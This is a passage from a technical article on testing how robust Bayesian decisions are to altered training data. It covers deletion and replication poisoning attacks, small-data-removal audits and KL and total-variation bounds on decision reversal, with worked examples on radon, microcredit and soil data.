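| Reactive, with weights updated for each query | 89% | 81% | 4.1 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both defences trained on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks. Adding noise to the attacks made a large difference. The mixture also included projected gradient descent, so its training covered the type of attack used in the test. The adversarial training baseline is fairly weak, since stronger versions train on attacks with many steps.

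The predicted probabilities were much worse than the labels. Under attack, every defended model had a log loss above 2.3, which is what a model would get by giving every digit a probability of 0.1. Even on unaltered images, the reactive defence had a log loss of 3.5, although it labelled 89% of them correctly. These models may be adequate for a system that only needs the most probable digit, but a system that uses the probabilities to weigh how serious different errors would be could do better by ignoring them.

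The results come from attacks, so they give upper estimates of robustness but do not certify it. The framework also assumes clean training data, an assumption that attacks like those of Naveiro and colleagues would violate. Arce and colleagues call robust decision-making a crucial next step. Their experiments measure accuracy, prediction error and log loss, but do not test a decision in which some errors are worse than others.

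## Testing with altered training data

Altered training data change the posterior itself, unlike an attack on the input at prediction time. A tester can therefore measure how far the posterior has moved and check separately whether the decision has changed. Some existing attacks pull the whole posterior towards a distribution the attacker chooses, while others change only the posterior averages that determine a decision.

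### The weighted posterior

In the attacks described here, the adversary deletes or copies observations but does not change their values. Write $v_i$ for the number of times that training pair $i$ appears in the altered data. It is 0 if the attacker deletes the pair, 1 if the attacker keeps it, and 2 or more if the attacker copies it. Each appearance contributes the pair's likelihood once, so the posterior becomes

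$$p_v(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{Z(v)}\; p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)^{v_i},$$

where $Z(v)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A budget $B$ limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, $\sum_i |v_i - 1| \le B$, and a second limit usually applies to the copies of any one pair.

Suppose a model has two possible parameter values, with posterior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and one training observation has a likelihood of 0.6 under the first value and 0.2 under the second. Deleting this observation lowers the odds of the first value from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of 0.57. Duplicating it raises the odds to 12:1, a probability of 0.92.

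Trying every possible attack is hopeless. There are about $10^{17}$ ways to choose 7 homes out of 919, and each choice would need a new posterior. The software therefore treats $v_i$ as a continuous number and works out how fast a posterior average changes with it. The derivative of $\log p_v$ with respect to $v_i$ is the pair's log likelihood minus the posterior average of that log likelihood. Multiplying by any function $h(w)$ and averaging gives

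$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v_i}\,\mathbb{E}_v[h(w)] = \mathrm{Cov}_v\big(h(w),\ \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big).$$

If an observation is more probable under parameters that make $h$ large, deleting it lowers the average of $h$. The software can estimate this covariance from ordinary posterior samples. In the two-value example, let $h$ be 1 for the first value and 0 for the second. The covariance is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times \ln 3 \approx 0.18$, so the predicted probability of the first value after a deletion is $0.8 - 0.18 = 0.62$, close to the true 0.57.

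### Steering the whole posterior

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, start from a complete target distribution $\pi_A(w)$, the posterior that the attacker would like the victim to have. They measure the distance to it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\, dw.$$

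The Kullback-Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$ is zero only if the distributions are identical, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it is the squared difference between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$.

Like total variation distance, this divergence does not by itself determine whether a decision changes. If an analyst acts on the sign of a coefficient's posterior mean and $\sigma$ is 1, moving the mean from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the decision, although the divergence is only 0.02. Moving the mean from 5 to 3 gives a divergence of 2 but leaves the decision unchanged. In *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024) say they know of no systematic way to connect the divergence to decisions that depend on a posterior mean.

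The attack minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A \,\|\, p_v)$ within the budget. Its derivative with respect to $v_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_v}[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)].$$

If an observation fits the current posterior better than it fits the target, its derivative is positive and the software lowers its $v_i$; if it fits the target better, the software adds copies of it. With the divergence in this order, the software needs only samples from the two distributions. The reverse order would also require a formula for the target's density.

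The objective is convex, so a search over fractional values of $v_i$ cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. But a real attack needs whole numbers, and rounding can make the attack less effective. In a simulated regression with 100 observations, some rounded attacks ended further from the target once the budget exceeded 40.

Carreau and colleagues also attacked a model of house prices in Boston. They took the posterior means, set the coefficient for the number of rooms to zero, simulated a data set from these values, and used the posterior for that data set as the target. Changing about 7% of the 404 observations moved the rooms coefficient from 3.2 to 0.8 and hardly moved the coefficient for a house's age.

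Much smaller changes were enough in a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico, which measured the profits of 16,560 households. The original posterior mean of the effect on profit was −4.71, and its 95% credible interval just included zero. Deleting or copying a total of 20 records, 0.12% of the data, changed the mean to 6.28 and moved the interval to between 0.02 and 12.43. A policymaker who expands microcredit only if the whole interval is above zero would reverse the decision.

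### Steering chosen averages or a decision

A complete target includes details that the attacker may not care about. The method of Naveiro and colleagues needs only a list of functions $h_1, \dots, h_m$ and a target value $t_j$ for the posterior average of each. It minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(\mathbb{E}_v[h_j(w)] - t_j\big)^2.$$

This is a special case of the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that compares two distributions through the averages of functions.

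An attacker can use the same formula to target a decision. Under parameters $w$, let $g_b(w)$ be the expected loss of the attacker's preferred action minus that of a rival action $b$. The preferred action is the only Bayes decision exactly when the posterior average of $g_b$ is negative for every rival. The attacker sets the target for each average to $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a safety margin. If the objective falls below $\gamma^2$, every average is within $\gamma$ of its target, so all of them are negative and the attack has succeeded.

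With $K$ actions, the attacker only has to make $K-1$ averages negative, however many parameters the model has. A full target also fixes every other mean, spread and correlation, and there may be no attack within the budget that matches them all.

Naveiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on a simulated regression with 200 observations and two predictors whose correlation was 0.8. They tried to move the first coefficient's posterior mean to 0 and allowed up to 100 changes, a deliberately large number. The full target kept everything else unchanged, and they measured the distance to it with a version of the maximum mean discrepancy that compares entire distributions.

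| Posterior means | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | about 2 | about −0.8 |
| Attack on the first mean only | about 0 | about 0.7 |
| Attack on the whole posterior | about 0.5 | about −0.6 |

The predictors tend to rise and fall together, so lowering one coefficient and raising the other changes the fit relatively little. The first attack could shift both coefficients in this way, but the second attack had to keep the second coefficient in place. When the correlation between the predictors was only 0.2, the two attacks did equally well.

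The attack on the mean had fewer constraints than the attack on the whole posterior but moved the second coefficient much further, so fewer constraints do not guarantee a smaller change to the posterior. Such an attack is not always more harmful, though. For an input with both predictors equal to 1, the attack on the mean lowers the prediction from about 1.2 to 0.7, while the attack on the whole posterior lowers it to −0.1. A tester should therefore target the quantity that the decision uses.

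### More uncertainty around a similar mean

The variance attack described earlier used this same simulated regression. With 100 changes, the better searches by Naveiro and colleagues raised the first coefficient's posterior variance from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28. Its posterior mean, originally about 2, shifted by at most about 0.15, which is small relative to the coefficient but can exceed the original posterior standard deviation of 0.12.

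Suppose one analyst acts if the posterior mean exceeds 1.5. The attack does not change this decision, because the mean stays at 2. A second analyst acts only if the coefficient has at least a 95% probability of exceeding 1.5. For a normal posterior centred on 2, this probability falls from almost 1 to about 0.83 when the attack raises the variance to 0.28. The second analyst's decision therefore reverses.

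The attack worked only with a suitable choice of function. The researchers first considered targeting the average of the squared coefficient, but this average also rises when the mean moves away from zero. Shifting the mean was easier, so the search did that and never raised the variance above its original value. A tester who had tried only this version might have concluded that the model's uncertainty was robust.

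### Deleting soil samples along the Meuse

The next study used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The model predicts the zinc concentration at each site from its elevation, its distance to the river and other measurements, and allows for similarity between nearby sites. The model's posterior has no closed form, so the attack relied entirely on posterior samples.

The coefficient for frequent flooding had a posterior mean of 0.42 and a 95% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.66. In one of the most effective runs, the attack deleted 20 sites, 13% of the data, and the mean fell to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. A regulator who restricts building only if the interval lies above zero would reverse the decision, but one who acts on the sign of the mean would not.

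A simpler way of choosing which sites to delete did much worse. Naveiro and colleagues scored each site by how strongly its zinc level supported a positive flooding effect and deleted the 20 highest-scoring sites. The interval then ran from 0.05 to 0.48, still above zero. The optimised attack had deleted only 8 of those 20 sites, because a site's effect on the result also depends on its other measurements and its neighbours.

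The number of deletions needed also depended on the search method. Ranking the sites once, by their covariances under the original posterior, did not bring the coefficient to zero even with 40 deletions. Updating the ranking after each deletion brought it to zero with 30, and the search over fractional values brought it close to zero with 20.

### How homes in other counties reverse a radon decision

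In the radon study described earlier, the attack targets a decision directly. A regulator has to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work costing 2,000, before anyone has measured its radon level. Doing nothing has a health cost of 700 for each picocurie per litre of radon, up to a cap of 50,000. The cap applies only above about 71 picocuries per litre, which is higher than any measurement in the survey. If we ignore the cap, the work is worthwhile when the expected radon level exceeds 2,000/700, or about 2.86 picocuries per litre.

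Under the original data, the expected health cost of 2,188 corresponded to a radon level of about 3.13, and the gap between health cost and remediation cost was 188. Naveiro and colleagues imagine a developer who wants to avoid remediation and, to escape notice, deletes only records of homes in other counties.

Those homes matter because the counties share parameters. The model treats the logarithm of a home's radon level as normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the county and on whether the measurement comes from the basement or the first floor. Each county's level is the sum of a common average, an effect of the uranium in its soil, and a county-specific deviation. All 85 counties share the common average, the uranium effect, the typical size of the deviations, and the variance $\sigma_y^2$ between homes. Deleting a home in one county therefore changes the estimates of these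 parameters and the predictions for every other county.

If $m$ is the predicted log radon level for the new home, its expected health cost for given parameters, again ignoring the cap, is

$$700\, e^{\,m + \sigma_y^2/2}.$$

The variance matters because radon costs rise with the level, not its logarithm, so a few very high levels raise the average considerably. An attacker can lower the expected cost by reducing $m$, $\sigma_y^2$, or both.

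Deleting the seven homes, which were spread over five counties, reduced the gap from 188 to −24. The sampling error of these estimates was only about 2. The software's target was −50, with a margin of 50, so the result was 26 off target but close enough to reverse the decision. In an approximate breakdown, the lower prediction for the county accounts for about 173 of the fall in cost and the smaller variance for about 46. A tester who monitored only the county's predicted level would miss about a fifth of the effect.

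Two of the deleted homes, in Carver County, had low radon levels, and deleting them raised the expected cost there. Deleting them probably helped the attack because unusually low readings also increase the estimated variance. A check for missing high readings would not have detected these deletions.

Reversing the decision may take more than seven deletions in other counties, because the researchers chose one where the decision was already close. The next section examines how much the regulator loses from the reversal.

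### The small-data-removal test

Data can also go missing without an attacker. For example, surveys fail to reach some people, who may differ from the rest. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) proposes checking whether removing a small share of the observations, such as 1%, would change a conclusion.

The test computes each observation's influence, the rate at which the quantity of interest changes with that observation's weight. The predicted effect of dropping several observations is minus the sum of their influences, so the analyst can find the worst set just by sorting the observations by influence. The analyst then drops that set and repeats the analysis. If the conclusion changes, the analyst has proved that it is not robust, even if the prediction was inaccurate.

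In the Mexican microcredit data, an ordinary regression estimated an effect on profit of −4.55. The test predicted that dropping one particular household would raise the estimate by 4.95, and repeating the analysis without that household gave an estimate of 0.4. Dropping 15 households gave an estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant positive effect.

A larger sample does not necessarily make a conclusion more robust to dropping data. Let $s$ be the standard error of the estimate multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, which stays roughly constant as the sample grows. If the influences of the data points follow a normal distribution, dropping the worst 1% moves the estimate by about $0.027s$ at any sample size. The usual 95% margin of error, $1.96s/\sqrt{n}$, is smaller than this shift once $n$ exceeds about 5,400. A large study can therefore have a narrow interval and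 still reach a conclusion that depends on 1% of its data. Broderick and colleagues would apply such results less confidently to other populations, but they do not recommend discarding them.

Nguyen and colleagues extend the test to posteriors sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For a posterior average, the influence is the covariance given earlier, so the samples from the original analysis are enough to compute it. An auditor would proceed as follows:

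1. Express the decision as a gap that changes sign when the decision changes, and set the largest share of data to drop.
2. For each observation, estimate the covariance between the gap and the observation's log likelihood.
3. Sort the observations and add up the predicted changes from the most harmful ones, up to the permitted share.
4. Resample the posterior draws in blocks, because neighbouring draws resemble each other, and repeat the calculation to get an interval for the predicted gap.
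5. Declare the decision non-robust if the whole interval is beyond zero. If the whole interval is on the original side, make no such declaration. If it includes zero, abstain and draw more samples.
6. Fit the model again without the flagged observations to check the prediction.

Step 4 took less than five seconds on the microcredit data, while fitting the model took about three minutes. The linear prediction is most reliable when the share of dropped data is small. For estimating the mean of normal data with known variance and a flat prior, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the prediction misses a fraction of the true change equal to the share of data dropped, so dropping 1% of the data means missing 1% of the change. They found the method less reliable for hierarchical models, the type used in the radon study, so refitting is especially important for those models.

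### Running a steering attack as an audit

Naveiro and colleagues point out that their simplest attack, which ranks observations once and deletes the top ones, is essentially the removal test when it targets a single average. Their more powerful searches repeat the calculation as the posterior moves. To run one, the auditor would:

1. Set the budget, the limit on copies, and any observations that the attacker cannot touch.
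2. Choose the target. For a decision, this is the set of expected-loss gaps and a margin. For the whole posterior, it is a distribution from which the software can draw samples.
3. Start with every $v_i$ equal to 1, draw posterior samples, estimate the derivatives, and adjust the $v_i$ within the budget.
4. Draw new samples from the altered posterior and repeat until the objective stops improving.
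5. Round the $v_i$ to whole numbers without exceeding the budget.
6. Fit the model to the altered data with separate, longer sampling runs, and compare the new gap with its sampling error.

Step 4 takes the most computation. Starting each run from the last samples of the previous one shortens it, but a large neural network would still need a lot of computation. The published experiments use regression models. Carreau and colleagues consider neural networks less attractive targets because their parameters rarely have a clear meaning. That objection doesn't apply to an attack on a decision, because the gap $g_b(w)$ at a chosen input depends only on the network's output probabilities and the losses.

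Both steering methods assume that the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and an attack on a decision also requires knowing the losses. An auditor normally knows all of this. The assumption is pessimistic for an outside attacker, but partial knowledge may be enough. When Carreau and colleagues repeated the Boston attack with a different prior, it selected similar observations.

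### When the search finds no reversal

If a reversal persists after refitting, the decision is not robust within that budget, apart from sampling error. Failing to find a reversal does not prove that the decision is robust. The objective for matching averages, unlike the full-posterior objective of Carreau and colleagues, is generally not convex, so the search can stop at a poor solution. The search's convergence guarantee assumes independent, exact posterior samples, which Markov chain Monte Carlo does not provide. Even with such samples, the search is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

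In the radon study, the search with a budget of six homes brought the gap to 0.0, with a sampling error of about 2, but did not reverse the decision. Naveiro and colleagues call seven homes the smallest successful budget for their settings, but a slightly better choice of six homes might also reverse the decision.

For the microcredit data, Nguyen and colleagues could not determine from their samples whether dropping up to 1% of the households (about 165) could produce a credible interval entirely above zero. Using the same model, Carreau and colleagues produced such an interval by deleting or copying 20 observations.

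## How far a posterior can move before the decision changes

Once the loss function is specified, a tester can calculate how far a distribution must move before the decision could change. In the late 1960s, Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs asked in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors* how much a probability estimate would have to change before a different option became best.

### A limit for two actions

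Let $p$ be the original posterior, $q$ an altered one, $a$ the Bayes decision under $p$, and $b$ another action. Let $g(w)$ be the extra loss from choosing $b$ instead of $a$ when the parameters are $w$. The expected-loss gap $\Delta = \mathbb{E}_p[g]$ is positive, and $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of $g$.

Total variation distance has two equivalent forms:

$$d_{TV}(p,q) = \sup_A |p(A) - q(A)| = \int \max(p(w) - q(w),\, 0)\,dw.$$

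The two forms agree because the event with the largest difference is the set of parameters to which $p$ gives more density than $q$ does. If $g_{\min}$ is the lowest value of $g$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[g] - \mathbb{E}_q[g] = \int (g - g_{\min})(p - q)\,dw \ \le\ R\, d_{TV}(p,q).$$

Subtracting $g_{\min}$ changes nothing, since $p$ and $q$ both integrate to one. For $b$ to become at least as good as $a$, the gap has to fall from $\Delta$ to zero or below, so the distribution has to move by at least

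$$d_{TV}(p,q) \ge \frac{\Delta}{R}.$$

With several rivals, the limit is the smallest of these ratios. The same argument applies to the posterior predictive distribution, with the output $y$ in place of $w$, so it covers prediction-time attacks.

With only two possible outcomes, the limit is exact. In the X-ray example, the extra loss from not treating ranges from −1 to 10, so $R$ is 11. At a pneumonia probability of 0.12, where the gap is 0.32, the limit is 0.32/11, or 0.029. This is the distance from 0.12 to the treatment threshold of 1/11.

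### The radon decision

In the radon study, remediation has a fixed cost and the health cost of doing nothing lies between 0 and 50,000, so $R$ is 50,000. The gap is 188, so the posterior must move at least 188/50,000, or about 0.0038, in total variation distance before the decision can change.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d_{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

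The decision can therefore reverse only if the divergence is at least $2 \times 0.00376^2$, or about 0.00003. Total variation distance is symmetric, so the same lower bound holds with $p$ and $q$ swapped.

This guarantee is safe but very conservative, because most changes of that size do not shift the posterior in a direction that affects the loss. If an attack moved the normal posterior of an unrelated parameter by one standard deviation, the total variation distance would be 0.38, a hundred times the limit, but the decision about the home in Lake County would not be affected.

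The limit also depends heavily on the cap of 50,000. Raising the cap to 500,000 would hardly change the expected cost but would make the limit ten times smaller.

To reverse the decision with a change of only 0.0038, an adversary would have to move that much probability from outcomes that cost 50,000 to outcomes that cost nothing, but the model gives almost no probability to such expensive outcomes. The share of the expected cost that comes from the most expensive outcomes gives a tighter limit. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, plot this share as a diagnostic called cumulative expected loss. To compute it, the tester sorts the sampled losses and adds them up from the highest.

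For a rough calculation, suppose the logarithm of a home's radon level has a standard deviation of 0.75 around its predicted value. The most expensive 1.7% of outcomes then contribute 188 to the expected cost, so an adversary would have to move at least 1.7% of the predictive distribution. Under the same assumption, the seven deletions by Naveiro and colleagues moved about 5% of it, or 13 times the original limit.

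### The worst distribution within a Kullback–Leibler ball

Watson and Holmes start from a radius $C$ and consider every distribution $q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \le C$, a set known as a Kullback–Leibler ball. They show that the highest expected loss of an action $a$ within the ball comes from reweighting the posterior by the exponential of the loss:

$$q_\lambda(w) = \frac{p(w)\,e^{\lambda L(a,w)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda L(a,w)}\big].$$

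The number $\lambda \ge 0$ grows with the radius. To see why this is the worst case, expand the divergence between any $q$ and $q_\lambda$ and rearrange:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(a,w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $q = q_\lambda$, so no other distribution with the same divergence from $p$ has a higher expected loss.

A test for reversals has to apply this worst-case calculation to the difference between two actions' losses. Each action has its own worst distribution, so comparing the two worst cases does not show whether any single distribution in the ball favours the rival. Watson and Holmes make this point, although their definition calls an action "dominated" when it beats every rival throughout the ball. They also write that the Kullback–Leibler divergence never exceeds the $L_1$ distance, which is twice the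 total variation distance. That is false in general, and Pinsker's inequality gives the correct bound.

Suppose a parameter can take three values, A, B and C. The chosen action's loss is 1 lower than the alternative's under A, equal to it under B, and 1 higher under C.

| Parameter value | Extra cost of the chosen action | Posterior | Multiply by | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.222 |
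| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.556 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.222 |

The chosen action is better by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 on average. Setting $\lambda$ to $\ln 2$ multiplies the three probabilities by 1/2, 1 and 2, which gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. These sum to $Z = 0.9$, and dividing by 0.9 gives the last column. A and C are now equally probable, so the actions tie.

At a tie, the expected difference in loss is zero, and the divergence reduces to $-\ln Z$, which is about 0.105. Any distribution with a smaller divergence leaves the choice unchanged. Total variation distance gives a limit of 0.3/2 = 0.15, which Pinsker's inequality converts to a divergence of 0.045, less than half the exact value.

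If C had no posterior probability, no reweighting could reverse the choice, because a Kullback–Leibler ball contains only distributions that reweight possibilities with positive posterior probability. A tester whose samples missed C would therefore find the decision perfectly robust.

There is also a quick approximation. Watson and Holmes prove that, at $\lambda = 0$, the worst expected loss rises with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. For small radii it follows that the divergence needed for a reversal is about

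$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(g)}.$$

In the example this gives 0.110 instead of 0.105. In the radon case, under the same assumption as before, the predicted cost has a standard deviation of about 1,900, so reversing the decision requires a divergence of at least about 0.005, more than 150 times the limit from Pinsker's inequality. The seven deletions moved the predictive distribution by a divergence of about 0.008, not far above this minimum, so the new limit is much more informative than Pinsker's about a well-aimed attack.

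### Changes in random directions

Data errors that aren't aimed at the decision will rarely shift the posterior in the worst direction. Watson and Holmes also give the posterior samples random weights, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution centred on equal weights, and count how often each action is best. A concentration parameter controls how unequal the weights tend to be.

The two methods can disagree. Watson and Holmes applied both to a fictitious choice between funding a vaccine and keeping the current treatment. Current treatment had a slightly lower expected loss but a greater risk of very high losses. When they compared the worst cases, vaccination became preferable at a very small radius. Under random weights, current treatment remained at least as likely as vaccination to be the best choice, even when the weights varied a lot. A tester concerned about an adversary needs the worst-case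 comparison, while random weights are more relevant to accidental errors.

### When the posterior is concentrated

Robert and Rousseau (2016) object in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks* that a fixed radius can give a "(probably) fake impression of robustness". With a lot of data, the posterior and the ball around it both become very narrow, even if the model is badly wrong.

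In the example, the posterior is approximately normal with variance $v/n$, and the loss is squared error. The expected loss at the posterior mean is $v/n$, and a radius of 0.15 allows it to roughly double. Since $v/n$ is tiny for a large data set, even the doubled loss looks harmless.

A faulty instrument could mislead a tester in this way. Suppose the gain from acting equals an average, so the tester should act only if that average is above zero. Individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 0.03. But the instrument adds 0.05 to every reading, so the true average is −0.02 and acting is a mistake. The table shows the divergence needed to reverse the decision.

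| Measurements | Posterior standard deviation | Divergence from the posterior | Divergence from the predictive distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.00045 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.00045 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 450 | 0.00045 |

With a fixed radius of 0.5 around the posterior, the tester would find that the decision reverses with 100 measurements but not with 10,000 or more, although the instrument is equally faulty each time. Robert and Rousseau suggest that $L_1$ neighbourhoods might behave differently, but are far from certain. Such neighbourhoods would not help much in this example, because with a million measurements the posteriors with and without the fault are 50 standard deviations apart, so their total variation distance is practically 1.

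Judging by the last column, a better approach is to put the ball around the predictive distribution for a new outcome. The fault moves that distribution by a divergence of 0.00125, however many measurements there are. At every sample size, a ball of that radius includes a distribution that reverses the decision.

Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, use a similar separation. Ambiguity here means uncertainty about which probability model is right. They derive a set of plausible models from the posterior, which shrinks as data accumulate. In case every model in the family is wrong, they add a Kullback–Leibler ball of fixed radius $\epsilon$ around each model's distribution of outcomes. If $\epsilon$ is at least the divergence of the true distribution from the closest model in the family, the worst-case evaluation does not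 underestimate the true loss in the limit of unlimited data.

This helps a tester decide where to put the ball, but it does not give a criterion for when the decision reverses. The tester does not know the true distribution, so the condition does not supply a value for $\epsilon$. The method also evaluates each action by its own worst case, so a tester looking for reversals would still have to apply the ball to the difference between two actions.

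Watson and Holmes acknowledge in their original article that choosing the radius is an open problem. They suggest considering radii only up to the point where 1% of the samples carry 99% of the weight. This limit prevents a few samples from dominating the calculation, but doesn't connect the radius to any real error. *Rejoinder* (Watson and Holmes, 2017), their reply to discussants, restates the central tenet of their approach.

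Robert and Rousseau think the difficulty arises because Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods are too abstract for people to have any intuition about their size. Where possible, they would limit some quantity of interest instead. In the radon study, this could be the detectors' error. If every detector had read 10% too high, the correct expected level would be about 2.84 picocuries per litre instead of 3.13. This is just below the threshold of 2.86, so the decision would reverse. An engineer can judge whether a 10% error is plausible much more easily than whether a divergence of 0.005 is.

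### A changed decision and a costly one

The expected-loss gap is also the regret from reversing the decision, which is the extra expected loss under the original posterior. In the radon study it is 188, about 9% of the remediation cost of 2,000. The small gap made the decision easier to reverse but also limited the regret.

The inequality that gives the $\Delta/R$ limit also bounds the regret. If the altered posterior $q$ favours action $b$, then $\mathbb{E}_q[g] \le 0$, so the regret under the original posterior is at most $R\,d_{TV}(p,q)$. With the same range of losses, an adversary would have to move at least 4% of the probability to cause an expected regret of 2,000.

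A small average regret can still matter. In the radon example, the developer saves 2,000 while future residents bear an expected health cost of 2,188. The average regret is only 188, but a much larger cost shifts from the developer to the residents. That regret is also an average over possible radon levels. If the home turns out to have 20 picocuries per litre, the health cost is 14,000.

Watson and Holmes distinguish decision robustness, where the best action stays the same, from loss robustness, where the expected loss of the chosen action hardly changes. They illustrate the difference with schedules for breast cancer screening, setting the loss from one screen at a thousandth of the loss from a case of clinical disease. The best schedule started at age 59 and repeated every 15 months, but very small changes to the model made another schedule better. When the random weights varied enough,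 the schedule most likely to be best was the one originally ranked last of the six compared. The expected losses of similar schedules were so close that choosing the wrong one would have made little difference, so reporting only the reversals would make this system look much more fragile than it is.

### Stable decision problems

In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1978) had already defined robustness by regret rather than by whether the action stays the same. Edwards, Lindman and Savage had earlier asked when different priors lead to similar posterior densities. Kadane and Chuang added a loss function and asked whether small errors in a person's beliefs or losses could lead to substantially worse decisions.

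Suppose two sequences of distributions, $F_n$ and $G_n$, both converge to the same belief $H$. The decision-maker chooses the action $D_n$ that is best, or very nearly best, under $G_n$, but the truth is $F_n$. Leaving aside errors in the loss itself, the problem is strongly stable if the regret always vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{F_n}[L(D_n, w)] - \inf_D \mathbb{E}_{F_n}[L(D, w)] \to 0.$$

The action may keep changing along the way, as long as the changes become harmless.

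The report *Stable Decision Problems* (Kadane and Chuang, 1976) considers a choice between two actions, one better when a quantity is at or below a threshold and the other better when it is above. If the decision-maker's distribution puts no probability exactly at the threshold, the problem is strongly stable. A tiny error may still change which action is chosen, but only when the two actions have nearly equal expected losses.

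A point mass at the threshold can make the problem unstable. Suppose the threshold is zero and the decision-maker is certain that the quantity is exactly zero. A belief that the quantity is $-1/n$ and a true value of $1/n$ both converge to zero, but the best action differs between them, and the regret stays the same however large $n$ becomes. The $\Delta/R$ limit still holds because the total variation distance between point masses at two different values is always 1. Kadane and Chuang's sense of convergence treats the two values as close, which is more appropriate if the likely error is a slightly wrong measurement.

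When a decision is a number, almost any change to the posterior shifts it slightly, so counting changed decisions is not informative. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, propose measuring how fast the Bayes decision changes as the prior moves towards the most damaging alternative in a stated set.

Kadane and Chuang prove that squared loss is unstable with any belief of finite variance when the unknown quantity can be any real number. For example, moving a millionth of the probability to the value one million changes the posterior by at most a millionth in total variation distance, but it shifts the mean, and therefore the Bayes decision, by about 1. The regret is also about 1, and moving even less probability does not remove it if that probability can be placed further away.

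Because $R$ is infinite, $\Delta/R$ is zero and the earlier limit guarantees nothing. Absolute loss is strongly stable as long as the expected loss is finite, and squared loss is strongly stable when the quantity has a known finite range. Anyone testing a system that predicts numbers should therefore check whether the quantity has a physical maximum before relying on any distance between posteriors.
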